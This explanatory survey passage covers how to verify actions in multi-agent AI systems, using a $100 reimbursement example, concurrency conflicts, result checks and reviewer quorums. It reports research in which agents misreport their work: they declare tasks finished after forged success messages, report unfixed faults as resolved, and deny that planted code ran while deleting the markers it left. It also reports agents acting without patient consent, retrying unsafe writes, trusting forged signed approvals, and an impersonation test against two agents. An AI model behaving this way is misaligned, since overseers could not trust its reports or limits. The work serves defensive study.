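The version number should come from the system's own record of what the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues let the models supply it, 43.7% of the proposals from Phi-4-mini, a small model, contained a different number from the one the model had been shown. As a result, 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. In the payment example, if agent B gave the version as 8 instead of 7, the ledger would accept the second $80.

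A version number also covers only its own record. If a manager withdraws approval for a software release but the release files stay the same, the files' version number does not change and the check passes. In tests by Santos-Grueiro, rereading the approval caught earlier withdrawals but missed those made after the reread. The remedy was a reservation, a single-use permit that the approval service issues for one exact action. The target system uses up the permit in the same step as it makes the change. A reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws approval, so it should last only a short time. But if that time is too short, reservations for legitimate actions expire while the actions wait in a queue.

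### When every check passes and the result is still wrong

A write can meet its condition and still lead to a bad result if another agent changes the facts straight afterwards. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example on a live computing cluster. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to set up a small trial release that copied one of those services.

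Agent A listed the faulty services before the trial release existed. Agent B read the original service's software version at 4.5 seconds and created the trial release from that version at 6.1 seconds. Agent A repaired the original service at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the trial release still had the faulty software and was waiting to receive real users.

A conditional write would not have helped, because what agent B had read was still true when it acted. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the trial release would have had the good version. Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks with such conflicts, and agents that worked at the same time without coordination got the right result in only 13% of trials.

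Databases usually prevent such conflicts either by locking everything a program has read until it finishes, or by letting programs run freely and restarting any that read data that has since changed. Both methods are inefficient for agents, which may take minutes where a database transaction takes milliseconds. In these tests, agents using locking were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working in turn. Agents using restarts were slower than those working in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

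Lyu and colleagues instead tell the affected agent what has changed and let it repair its own work. This was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work in turn, with correctness about 5% lower. In five of 100 trials, the agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Unlike a conditional write, their method relies on the model to judge whether a change matters. It also needs a way to undo actions. Since nobody can undo a payment, the system holds each payment until all agents ahead of the paying agent in a fixed order have finished.

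Another option is to refuse a write if anything the agent has read has since changed. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that program together. Its system also returns the current text of the file so that the agent can try again. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the resulting code passed an average of 82.5% of tests per project, compared with 63.8% when each agent worked on its own copy and the copies were merged at the end. The version check may not explain the whole gain, because the agents also shared one workspace and left notes for each other in the code.

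This approach depends on knowing everything an agent has read. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a system that infers this from the agents' network traffic, but according to Lyu and colleagues, 74% of reads in one of its programming tests did not appear in that traffic. The approach would also have let agent B create the faulty trial release, because nothing B had read had changed by then.

### What readiness checks cost

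The checking itself is fast. In He and Yu's prototype, the typical time from looking up the obligations to carrying out the action was about 5 milliseconds with one obligation and 25 with eight. These figures exclude evidence gathering, which can take much longer.

Evidence can also expire while the controller waits for a slower check. *Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a failover in which a lag reading takes 1.2 seconds and is valid for 5, while confirming the fencing takes 6. If the controller finishes the lag reading 2.4 seconds after the start and only then begins the fencing check, that check finishes at 8.4 seconds, one second after the lag reading has expired. If the controller instead takes the lag reading during the last 1.2 seconds of the fencing check, all the evidence is ready and current at 7.2 seconds.

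In simulations, planning backwards from the deadline in this way produced valid evidence in 1,075 of 1,200 cases, compared with 647 for a scheduler that worked forwards. The number of plans with expired evidence fell from 440 to 12. The simulations assume that the planner has a good estimate of how long each check takes.

Gathering evidence can itself be risky. A system might have to freeze the live database briefly to confirm that it could reverse a failover, and the freeze needs its own readiness check. If that check required evidence from the failover test, neither could start. He and Yu avoid such loops by requiring every diagnostic action to be less risky than the action it supports.

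A policy that refuses a failover when required readings are missing can also keep a database offline even though its replica is healthy. A failover usually becomes necessary because something has broken, and the same fault may have cut off those readings. A company can name a person to decide in that situation, but that person will have to decide without the readings too.

Agents may also keep retrying after an action is refused. Zheng and colleagues told four small models that a write had failed, in cases where no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when the notice reported only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, but 1.6% of the time when it named the failed condition and gave the current value.

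The hardest problem to notice is an obligation missing from the policy. If a policy doesn't require fencing, which cuts off the old primary, failovers that leave two primaries running will still receive valid certificates, and more evidence about the replica won't reveal the mistake. The policy in He and Yu's trials required zero lag, a healthy replica and proof that the failover could be reversed, but it didn't require fencing, and their simulated database didn't model it. Their result of zero harmful failovers therefore doesn't account for the danger of two active primaries.

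## Checking the result of an action

A precondition check ends before the action begins, so it can't show what the action did. Even if the gate has confirmed the manager's approval and the payment service has returned "success", the employee may not have received the $100. The service may have queued the instruction and then lost it, sent the money to an old bank account, or paid $10 because of a misplaced decimal point.

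Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to add a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty when the traveller checks in and finds out.

### What a result check can read

There are four places to look for the effect of an action, and each leaves different errors undetected.

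| What the check reads | For the reimbursement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's response | "Success" from the payment service | A payment that the service accepted but never made |
| The visible interface | "Paid" on the expense page | A page that shows a change the server hasn't stored |
| The stored state | The entry in the ledger | The order of events, and changes that somebody later reversed |
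| The history of changes | A dated log of the approval, the payment and any edits | Changes made by a route that the log doesn't cover |

The response and the page only describe the record, so they can be wrong even when the record is right. The ledger may not show whether the manager approved the expense before or after the payment went out. Checking the order requires a history of both events, stored where the agent can't edit it.

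### A forged success message

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how web-browsing agents handle problems on a website. They built seven websites, including copies of an email service, a shop and a patient portal, and wrote 519 tasks. Each agent did every task twice, once on the normal site and once on a version with a deliberate problem, such as a slow response, a decoy product or a forged success message. A competent user could notice and work around every problem.

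Software compared each site's stored data before and after the run. A run passed only if the agent had made every required change and left protected data unchanged. In one task, the agent had to mark five unread invoice emails as read. It failed if it marked only four, or if it marked all five and an unrelated message. The software also matched each required change to a separate actual change. If it had only counted new orders, an agent could have passed by ordering one item twice and forgetting another.

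The problems lowered the pass rates of six agents that read web pages as text by 22.9 percentage points on average. Forged success messages had the largest effect. In these runs, the site intercepted the agent's request and returned a normal success response, sometimes with a "Saved" banner on the page, but left the stored data unchanged. The agents failed 70% of these 504 runs, and the failure rate ranged from 62% to 94% by model.

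In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return, received the forged response and declared the task finished at its fifth step, without opening the order to check whether its status had changed. The same agent completed the task on the normal site.

Some of the 70% would have failed anyway, because the agents also failed many tasks on the normal sites, and some runs combined a forged response with another problem. In tasks with only one problem, pass rates still fell by 51.5 points when a request was silently ignored, compared with 4.8 points when there were decoys. Yin and colleagues don't treat this as proof of cause, since they did not assign the problems to tasks at random.

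Four of the six agents ended at least 99% of their runs on the altered sites by declaring the task finished, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. An agent that always declares completion gives no information by doing so:

P(failed | declared finished) ≈ P(failed)

The other two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, declared only about 65% of runs finished, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had failed. These rates apply to sites built to cause trouble, and newer models may check more often. GPT-5.4-mini, the agent with the 85% rate, also failed about two thirds of the tasks on the normal sites.

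People coped better with the problems, which lowered their pass rate on 140 of the tasks by 10.0 points at the first attempt and by 5.7 points when they repeated the task. Looking again was often enough to get past a problem, because some forged responses affected only the first few requests. In one shopping task, the first two attempts to add an item to the cart had no effect, and the third worked.

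A second reading worked because the true state was still visible. Software that could also forge the second reading would defeat this check. The result check for a payment should therefore read the ledger over its own connection rather than through the agent's browser.

### Successful calls that leave the wrong data

A forged response hides the fact that nothing happened. A tool can also carry out a request correctly but leave the wrong data because the agent asked for the wrong thing. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this in *One Success Isn't Reliability* using ThinkingBox, a test environment for agents that do office work. They gave each model 507 workflows in areas such as retail, car insurance and staff IT support, and ran each workflow 20 times from a fresh copy of the records.

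They then gave each failed run one main label. On average across 14 models, 10.3% of failed runs had a call that successfully changed the data but left it wrong, for example by updating the wrong customer's record. In an earlier round with 12 models, Microsoft put the figure at 12.1%. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Failed runs, as a share of all runs | Wrong data after a successful call, as a share of failed runs | The same, as a share of all runs |
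|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| o3-pro | 80.7% | 27.8% | 22.4% |

The last column multiplies the other two. Its values may be too low, because a run with several faults received only one label. Most failures (79.9%) had a more visible cause: the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. Even after such an error or lookup, the agent sometimes carried on as if the action had succeeded.

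An agent that completes a workflow correctly once may also fail the next time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the workflows. A company that saw an agent update one claim correctly would still need to check the next update.

ThinkingBox computes a fingerprint of the final database and compares it with the fingerprint of the correct one. It generally ignores the order in which an agent calls its tools, because an agent might open the support ticket before the booking, or repeat a lookup after a network error, and still get the right result. When a requirement leaves no record in the database, such as telling the traveller that a quiet room isn't guaranteed, a second model answers a narrow question about the agent's reply.

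Comparing whole databases works in a test because every run starts from known records and nobody else is writing to them. In a company's finance database, other payments arrive all the time, so a fingerprint of the whole database would not match the predicted one. A result check there has to specify which records and fields the action should change.

### When to check, and for how long

Checking the right field at the wrong moment can still give a misleading result. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents repair faults in business software running on a live cluster of machines. To test their own checks, the researchers modified one task so that no repair could last, because a process outside the agent's reach restored a database fault about once a second.

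One agent configuration ran this task 17 times. It falsely reported the fault as resolved in 11 runs and reported it as unresolved in the other 6. Before each false report, the agent had checked the database with a write, which succeeded in the short interval before the fault returned. The benchmark's own outcome checks marked all 11 runs as failures. On the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

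The experiment says little about how often agents make this mistake, because it used one configuration on a task designed to be impossible. It does show why a single test is weak evidence that a repair will last. If a system works for a share w of the time, one test at a random moment passes with probability w, and k independent tests all pass with probability

wᵏ

With w = 0.5, a single test passes half the time, and five independent tests all pass about 3% of the time. Tests at regular intervals aren't independent, though. If a fault returns once a minute and the check also runs once a minute, every reading may fall in the same healthy interval. Monitoring continuously for longer than one full cycle of the fault avoids this.

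The benchmark monitors the system for 180 seconds after the agent stops work. New traffic keeps arriving during this time, and software compares error rates and response times with those of a healthy system. Separate safety checks restart the repaired service or trigger the fault again, because a setting may exist only in a running program's memory. They also look for damaged data and for changes outside the agent's remit.

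Fu and colleagues classified 1,948 failed runs in the main benchmark. In 782 of them, a change was in place when the agent declared the repair complete, but it was lost after the restart or the next trigger. In 756 runs, some of them also among the 782, the agent declared success while the service was still performing outside its limits. Sometimes a queue was still emptying or a restart was still under way. More often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that waiting would not repair.

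Agents that checked their own work more did not get better results. Among runs in which the agent had made the complete repair, 52.3% of those with nine or more read-only checks passed, compared with 63.4% of those with fewer than five. Harder tasks may have prompted more checks. But some agents spoiled a working repair by continuing to adjust it. Of the runs with no further changes, 69.6% passed, compared with 53.0% of those with further changes. This is a reason to leave the final check to a separate read-only checker, as StateAct does.

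How long to monitor a result depends on what could undo it. Three minutes of monitoring will catch a fault that returns every minute, but not a nightly job that overwrites the repaired setting. A payment can appear in the ledger within seconds and be returned days later because the employee has closed the account. A company could check the ledger immediately and the bank statement after a few days, and describe the payment as "sent" in the meantime.

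### What a correct end state misses

An end-state check covers only the fields it compares. In one shopping task by Yin and colleagues, the agent must add the cheapest electronics item to the cart. The check requires the right product and a quantity of one, but accepts any price on the cart entry because the shop fills that in. This is sensible only if the shop's price data is correct. A reimbursement check that reads only the ledger would miss that the agent also emailed the employee's bank details to a supplier.

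A complete comparison of the data would still not show how the agent reached the end state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the correct end state but breaks a rule along the way. These runs don't overlap with the false successes Advani counted, which all ended in the wrong state.

Cao and colleagues examined airline and retail tasks in which a simulated customer asks for help. They had GPT-5 check each successful run for six kinds of violation by the agent: taking a forbidden action, misstating policy, misstating data, misreporting its own actions, disregarding a request and leaving a question unanswered.

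| Model | Retail successes with a violation | Airline successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 56% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 76% | 78% |

The researchers read all 131 airline cases and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. The figures are high partly because the definition is broad. Forbidden actions made up only 24% to 35% of the violations in the airline tasks, and most of the others were things the agent said. Telling a customer the wrong refund rule is a fault, but it differs from issuing a refund without permission. The three models are also no longer the newest.

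*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, provides more recent and more direct evidence about permission. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (27.6%). In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Across all runs, most missing permissions concerned the patient's consent, and the largest group was exchanges of patient information without it. Correcting a database afterwards cannot restore confidentiality, and the database may look the same whether or not the patient consented.

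*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one rule violation in 48 of the 58 runs in which an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had received a perfect score for the outcome. The rules include asking for confirmation and checking the result after an action. Skipping a check that would have passed does no harm on that occasion, but an agent that habitually skips the check will also skip it when something has gone wrong.

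Later changes can also erase the evidence. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simple data task in a folder containing a planted file. The file had the same name as a standard Python module, so a program could load it by mistake. If loaded, the planted file wrote a marker file to the disk and otherwise worked normally.

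The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials with 15 models. Agents then deleted the marker in 6 of those trials and overwrote it in 4. They may only have been tidying up, but anyone who looked for the original marker afterwards would not have found it. A monitor outside the agents' environment had logged every change to the files, so the researchers could still tell what had happened. Three agents denied in their final reports that the code had run, although the log recorded 19 runs in one of those trials.

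In one trial, the end state also made it look as if the planted code had run when it had not. The agent had saved its own report under the marker's name, so a check that looked only for a file of that name would have raised a false alarm.

### The reimbursement as a set of checks

For the $100 expense, "the payment worked" breaks down into five conditions. Each requires its own evidence.

| Condition | What to read | An error it catches |
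|---|---|---|
| The right amount | The ledger entry, and later the bank statement | The service paid $10 |
| The right payee | The account number on the entry, and the employee's bank details at the time of approval | The money went to a stranger's account under the employee's name |
| Paid once | Every ledger entry for the expense, including old ones | A retry sent a second $100 |
| Nothing else changed | All changes made by the agents or the payment service during the task | An agent edited the employee's bank details |
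| Approved before payment | The dated history of the approval and the payment | The manager approved the expense an hour after the payment |

The amount and the payee can be checked by simple comparison, provided the expected values come from the approval and not from the agent's proposal. If the agent proposed $1,000 by mistake and the service paid $1,000, a check against the proposal would pass. The payee check has a similar weakness. If an agent with access to the personnel system entered a different account number there before proposing the payment, the ledger and the personnel record would still agree. Only the history of the personnel record, or a copy of the details from the time of approval, would expose the change.

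To establish that the company paid once, the check has to count entries in the whole ledger. Let L be the ledger and x the expense. The condition is then

|{e ∈ L : e pays x}| = 1

A check for duplicate payments that counts only the entries added during the task would miss a payment made last week. A search by expense number can also miss a duplicate, because somebody may have submitted the same train ticket under two numbers. Searching for other payments of $100 to the same employee would find the duplicate, along with some legitimate payments that a person would have to rule out.

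"Nothing else changed" means that every change the agents or the payment service made belongs to an action that the gate permitted. Other people are working in the database, so the rest of it may still change. The check therefore has to identify who made each change, which is easier if each agent has its own login. It also has to cover every system the agents can write to, such as email and the personnel records, not just the ledger.

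The end state doesn't show whether approval came before payment. If the payment went out at 9:40 and the manager approved the expense at 10:40, the database shows an approved expense and a completed payment, just as it would if the approval had come first. Comparing timestamps can reveal the order, but the clocks of two systems may differ by more than the time between the events. It is safer for the gate that authorizes payments to store, with each permit, the version of the approval it relied on. A reviewer can then look up that version without comparing clocks.

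These checks can't stop a payment that has already gone out, but they can keep the system from reporting it as complete, hold back later steps that depend on it and prompt somebody to recover the money. They can also reveal a fault in the gate. If the ledger contains a payment without a matching permit, something reached the payment service without going through the gate, and the company has to close that route as well as recover the $100.

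## What approval by other agents does and does not establish

In a multi-agent system, the evidence that somebody approved a payment may come from other agents. Suppose three agents review the $100 expense, and each signs the statement "the manager has approved this expense" if it finds that she has. The payment tool accepts the statement once two of the three have signed. If two reviewers misread the same email and sign, the tool will accept the statement because the signatures are valid, even though the manager never approved the expense.

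A signed statement of this kind is an attestation. It raises three questions, which need different evidence:

| Question | What answers it | For the $100 expense |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the statement? | A digital signature | Reviewers A and B signed it |
| Did the right parties endorse it? | A signing rule | The rule requires two of the three reviewers |
| Is it true? | The authoritative record | The finance database lists no approval |

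When the manager signs the expense, her signature is itself the approval, so it establishes that the expense was approved. The reviewers only report that she approved it. Signed statements that the tests passed or that a file is gone are also only reports, and more signatures do not change whether they are true.

### The authority cut

Zhu and colleagues measure the strength of a signing rule by its authority cut. This is the smallest number of compromised signers who could produce a valid proof of a false claim. If 𝒬 is the collection of groups whose signatures the rule accepts, the cut is the size of the smallest group:

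κ_A = min |Q|, taken over all groups Q in 𝒬

The cut is one if a single signature is enough and two if two of three signatures are required. If the company makes an exception that lets the finance director's agent sign alone in urgent cases, the cut is one, however many signatures the normal route requires.

The cut rests on four assumptions:

- Each signer controls its own key, and nobody can forge or share keys.
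- Honest signers do not sign false claims that lack support.
- A compromised signer can sign any well-formed false claim.
- The software that checks the proof cannot look up the truth for itself.

The assumption about honest signers is weakest for language models. An agent that misreads the manager's reply will sign a false statement even if nobody has compromised it. Shared keys are another common weakness, because three agents that use one service account are effectively one signer. A company can remove the last limitation by having the gate read the finance database, which would expose the false claim no matter how many reviewers had signed it.

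### How models respond to signed approvals

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether signatures change what models do, again using paired tasks that differ only in whether the claim is true. In a study of 24 tasks, some claims were unsigned, and others were signed, with a verified identity and delegated authority. When the claim was false, signing it raised the rate at which models requested the protected action by 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 33.3 to 37.5 points for Nemotron 3 Super.

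Requests rose by about as much on true claims as on false ones, and the two rates stayed within 4.2 points of each other, as expected because the inputs were identical. Authenticated delegation made the models much more willing to act but no better at spotting false claims.

That study presented identity and authority together, but another, with 60 tasks and three models, presented a verified identity without any authority. With or without that identity, Claude requested the action on none of the false claims and Llama 4 Maverick requested it on 98.3%. The verified identity lowered Nemotron's rate on false claims from 50.0% to zero but also lowered its rate on true claims by 56.7 points, so Nemotron had only become more reluctant to request the action. Metadata that gave nobody any authority brought Nemotron's rate to 83.3% for true and false claims alike. Showing a model who signed a message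 therefore has no predictable effect on its caution.

Stricter signing rules can also hold up legitimate work. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims. In a separate test with Llama, the tool checked the proofs itself and carried out none of the false actions when there were fewer compromised signers than the threshold, and all of them when the threshold was reached. Llama was the only model to pass the test's entry checks, some of which concerned its behaviour, so the result mainly confirms how the tool works. Under a two-of-three rule, two compromised reviewers would be enough to get the unapproved $100 paid.

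### Five reviewers and one stale source

Honest reviewers can also all be wrong for the same reason. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) therefore count faults in what the reviewers read as well as faults in the reviewers.

Suppose a payment tool requires signatures from three of five reviewers, who each check whether the manager's approval still stands. The manager withdrew her approval this morning. One reviewer reads the live finance database and another reads the manager's email, but the other three read last night's copy of the database. Those three sign in good faith, and the tool pays. The authority cut of this rule is three, but one stale copy was enough to produce all three signatures.

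He and Yu call their measure the structural cut, κ_E. For a rule that requires m approvals, the cut is the smallest number of faults that together affect at least m reviewers. A fault may be an outdated source, which affects everyone who reads it, or a reviewer's own mistake, which affects only that reviewer. The stale copy affects three reviewers, so the cut is one.

If the list of faults is complete and records everyone each fault can reach, at least κ_E of them must occur before the tool carries out an unsafe action. An incomplete list can make this number, the cut, look higher than it is, but never lower. In this example, last night's copy came from the live database, so a false entry that a clerk made yesterday would reach four of the five reviewers. If the list omits the clerk's error, a rule requiring four signatures appears to have a cut of two, but its cut is actually one.

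### Why adding reviewers does not help

The company might respond by adding reviewers who read other sources. He and Yu prove that this cannot raise the cut if the number of required approvals stays the same:

1. Let Q be the original group of reviewers, m the number of approvals required and k the structural cut. By definition, some set of k faults reaches at least m reviewers in Q.
2. Add reviewers to form a larger group Q′, without changing what the original reviewers read. The same k faults still reach the same m reviewers.
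3. The tool still requires only m approvals, so those m reviewers can still authorise the payment.
4. Therefore k faults are enough to defeat Q′ as well, and κ_E(Q′) ≤ κ_E(Q).

Adding reviewers can even lower the cut, as the last two rows of this table show. The table treats the sources as separate and leaves out shared origins such as the clerk's error.

| Approvals required | What the reviewers read | Structural cut |
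|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Three read the old copy, and two read separate sources | 1 |
| 3 of 7 | The same, plus two more with separate sources | 1 |
| 4 of 7 | The same seven reviewers | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | Five separate sources | 3 |
| 3 of 3 | Three separate sources | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | The same three, plus two who share the first reviewer's source | 1 |

The company can raise the cut by requiring more approvals or by giving the existing reviewers different sources. Requiring more approvals also makes it easier for one mistaken reviewer to block a legitimate payment.

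He and Yu simulated a rule requiring approval from two of three reviewers, with a fault in one source of information. When all three reviewers relied on that source, the rule let through 97.3% of unsafe actions. Labelling the reviewers as three different models barely changed the figure (96.8%), while giving them separate sources cut it to 6.7%. The reviewers were simple programs with failure rates set by the researchers, so these results check the arithmetic and do not show how language models behave. The paper includes 120 tasks for testing real models but reports no results from them.

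### What sharing does to the error rate

The structural cut counts faults but does not show how likely they are. Suppose each of three reviewers is wrong 10% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two reviewers err or when all three do:

P(wrong majority) = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all their errors come from one shared source, the reviewers are always right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single reviewer.

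Majority voting loses much of its benefit when reviewers partly rely on the same source. Suppose the shared source is wrong 5% of the time, and each reviewer's independent mistakes raise its total error rate to 10%. The majority of three reviewers is then wrong in about 5.8% of cases, about twice the rate for three fully independent reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time.

Adding reviewers without raising the number of required approvals makes false approvals more likely, even if all errors are independent. When all three reviewers must approve, a false claim passes 0.1% of the time. If the company adds two more reviewers and still requires three approvals, the rate rises to 0.86%, because any three of the five can mistakenly approve the claim.

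### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors, because models often fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one public leaderboard and 60% on another. Both rates were about double the baseline or higher, and more accurate models had more errors in common.

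Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry as much information as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

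independent judges. With nine judges and the measured correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it above about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People disagree about many of these sentences, and several of the models are old, so the figures may not apply to questions such as whether an expense has been approved.

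Newer models also fail together on mathematics. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). Voting among their answers could not have produced a correct answer to any of those problems. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted only 2.1%, so pairwise comparisons can underestimate how often every model on a panel fails on the same problem.

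For a rule that requires two approvals, the danger is that both reviewers accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the probability of this in terms of each reviewer's error rate on false claims, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

One study examined 15 models, mostly by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model were wrong 10% of the time, that change would reduce the rate at which both accept a false claim from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the model from the other family were wrong 15% of the time, the rate would be 4.3%, which would cancel the benefit.

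The measured benefit of pairing reviewers from different families was similarly small. Both reviewers accepted 8.9% of false claims when the pair came from different families, compared with 9.8% when it came from one family. When the verdicts were read another way, pairs from different families did slightly worse (8.9% compared with 8.4%). A company choosing a second reviewer should therefore give more weight to the reviewer's accuracy than to who made it.

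Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. A reviewer that accepts both "the manager approved this expense" and "the manager did not approve this expense" must be wrong about one of them. Two reviewers that each accept both statements share that error. The test misses reviewers that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, and these are more convincing than reviewers that contradict themselves.

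Some evidence suggests that a second model finds different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. A Claude review and a review by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may reflect that model's ability more than its independence. The records of the Claude reviews are also less reliable because they contain no raw model output.

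### Two agents that confirmed each other

Doug and Mira, two agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues, ran on the same model and had the same owner, Andy. A researcher emailed both of them, claiming to be the real Andy and warning that an impostor had taken over his email and his account on Discord, a chat service. Both agents correctly rejected the story. To make sure, they messaged Andy's Discord account and got the reply "I am still me, your creator". They took this as proof, and one of them said that both catching the attempt was "good redundancy".

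An impostor in control of Andy's account could have sent the same reply, and the agents would probably have reached the same conclusion. Their check therefore could not distinguish a safe account from a stolen one. Their agreement added no evidence because both relied on that account, so an attacker needed to control only that account to mislead them both. Confirming Andy's identity would have required a channel that an impostor could not control, such as a phone call to somebody who knew him. Shapira and colleagues note that agents often have no access to trusted people outside the platforms in question.

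Discussion can make reviewers' opinions even less independent. In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) analyse a mathematical model in which every reviewer moves part of the way towards the group's average opinion in each round. If they move halfway, their differences shrink to an eighth after three rounds, while any error they all share stays the same size. With five reviewers, requiring all of them to agree then works roughly like a majority vote on their opinions before the discussion. If each reviewer initially had an independent 10% chance of error, the chance of a false approval would rise from 0.001% to 0.86%.

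Their own system counts separate physical sources of evidence rather than agreeing agents. For a database that has stopped responding, these might be a direct query, a management connection that bypasses the main network, and the service that records which machine is in charge. A company that does use a panel of reviewers can at least collect each verdict before the reviewers see one another's.

### Critics with a veto

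Some errors can't be caught by checking a database, because no record lists the right answer. For example, an agent may join two tables on the wrong column or draw a chart that misrepresents a trend. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* that critic agents can catch such errors if they have the power to stop the work. In the financial analysis system they built at Isotopes AI, a planner writes down the criteria for success before work begins. Separate critics then check the code, the charts and the final output against those criteria. Any critic can send the work back, and the agent that did the work cannot approve it.

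In one task, the system had to match nine invoices to a company's expenses. The code critic found that the extracted data lacked some invoice numbers, dates and amounts. The tables had the right structure, so the next steps would have run without an error message and produced plausible but wrong matches.

Of 522 customer sessions, 130 passed the critics on the first attempt. The code and chart critics sent work back in 344 sessions that later succeeded, and the output critic did so in another 7. Users rejected the result in the remaining 41 (7.9%). Rework accounted for 38.6% of the computing charges in the sessions that needed it.

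These figures are weaker evidence for using critics than they seem. A session counted as a success if the user did not reject the result, but users can miss errors too. Nobody measured how often the critics rejected correct work, so some of the 351 recoveries may have involved work that was already correct.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also multiply the error rates of the layers as if these were independent, and report that the result matches the 7.9% they observed:

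(392 / 522) × (48 / 392) × (41 / 48) = 41 / 522

The match is automatic, because the intermediate numbers cancel out, and so it is no evidence of independence.

The researchers' comparison with a single agent is small. On the invoice task, a single agent found the correct $40 discrepancy in 6 of 10 attempts, while the full system was right in 18 of 20. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify five of its correct answers, it changed three of them to wrong ones. This suggests that a separate critic works better than self-review, but the full system also had a planner, specialised agents and different tools, so the critics may not explain the whole difference.

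The working agent can ignore advice but not a veto. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) compared a dedicated reviewer with a group discussion on mathematics problems. The reviewer's warnings were right more often (86.1% compared with 64.4%), but the system with the reviewer solved fewer problems because the solver could acknowledge a warning and still leave its answer unchanged.

Letting any one critic veto an output increases false rejections. Suppose three critics each miss 10% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of bad outputs pass, but the critics reject 14.3% of good ones (1 − 0.95³). If all three miss the same bad outputs, 10% of bad outputs pass.

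Letting a reviewer replace a proposal is riskier than letting it block one. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had two small models review choices between policies. When the models could replace any proposal, each changed 85 of 96 correct proposals to worse ones. Ali then let a replacement take effect only if the reviewer showed, in a form that software could check, that the proposal broke a mandatory rule and the replacement did not. All 96 correct proposals were kept, and the reviewers repaired as many violations as before.

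The restriction is a drawback when a proposal is acceptable but not the best. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, models without the restriction found the best option for many such proposals, and the restriction prevented all of these improvements. The restriction is therefore better suited to checking whether a payment is allowed than to finding the cheapest supplier.

### When a reviewer adds information

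A reviewer is most useful when it has evidence that the working agent did not have. In an example from *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared the task complete. A separate critic then tried a line with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed it. The agent could run the failing test itself, so it did not have to trust the critic's opinion.

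In another episode that Shapira and colleagues describe, Doug also gave Mira new information. A researcher had separately asked both agents to move a file, and Mira complied but Doug refused. Doug told Mira that the researcher had made the same series of requests to both agents, which Mira could not have known from its own conversation. Mira then said it would stop complying with such requests. Doug's warning was still a claim, but the emails could confirm it.

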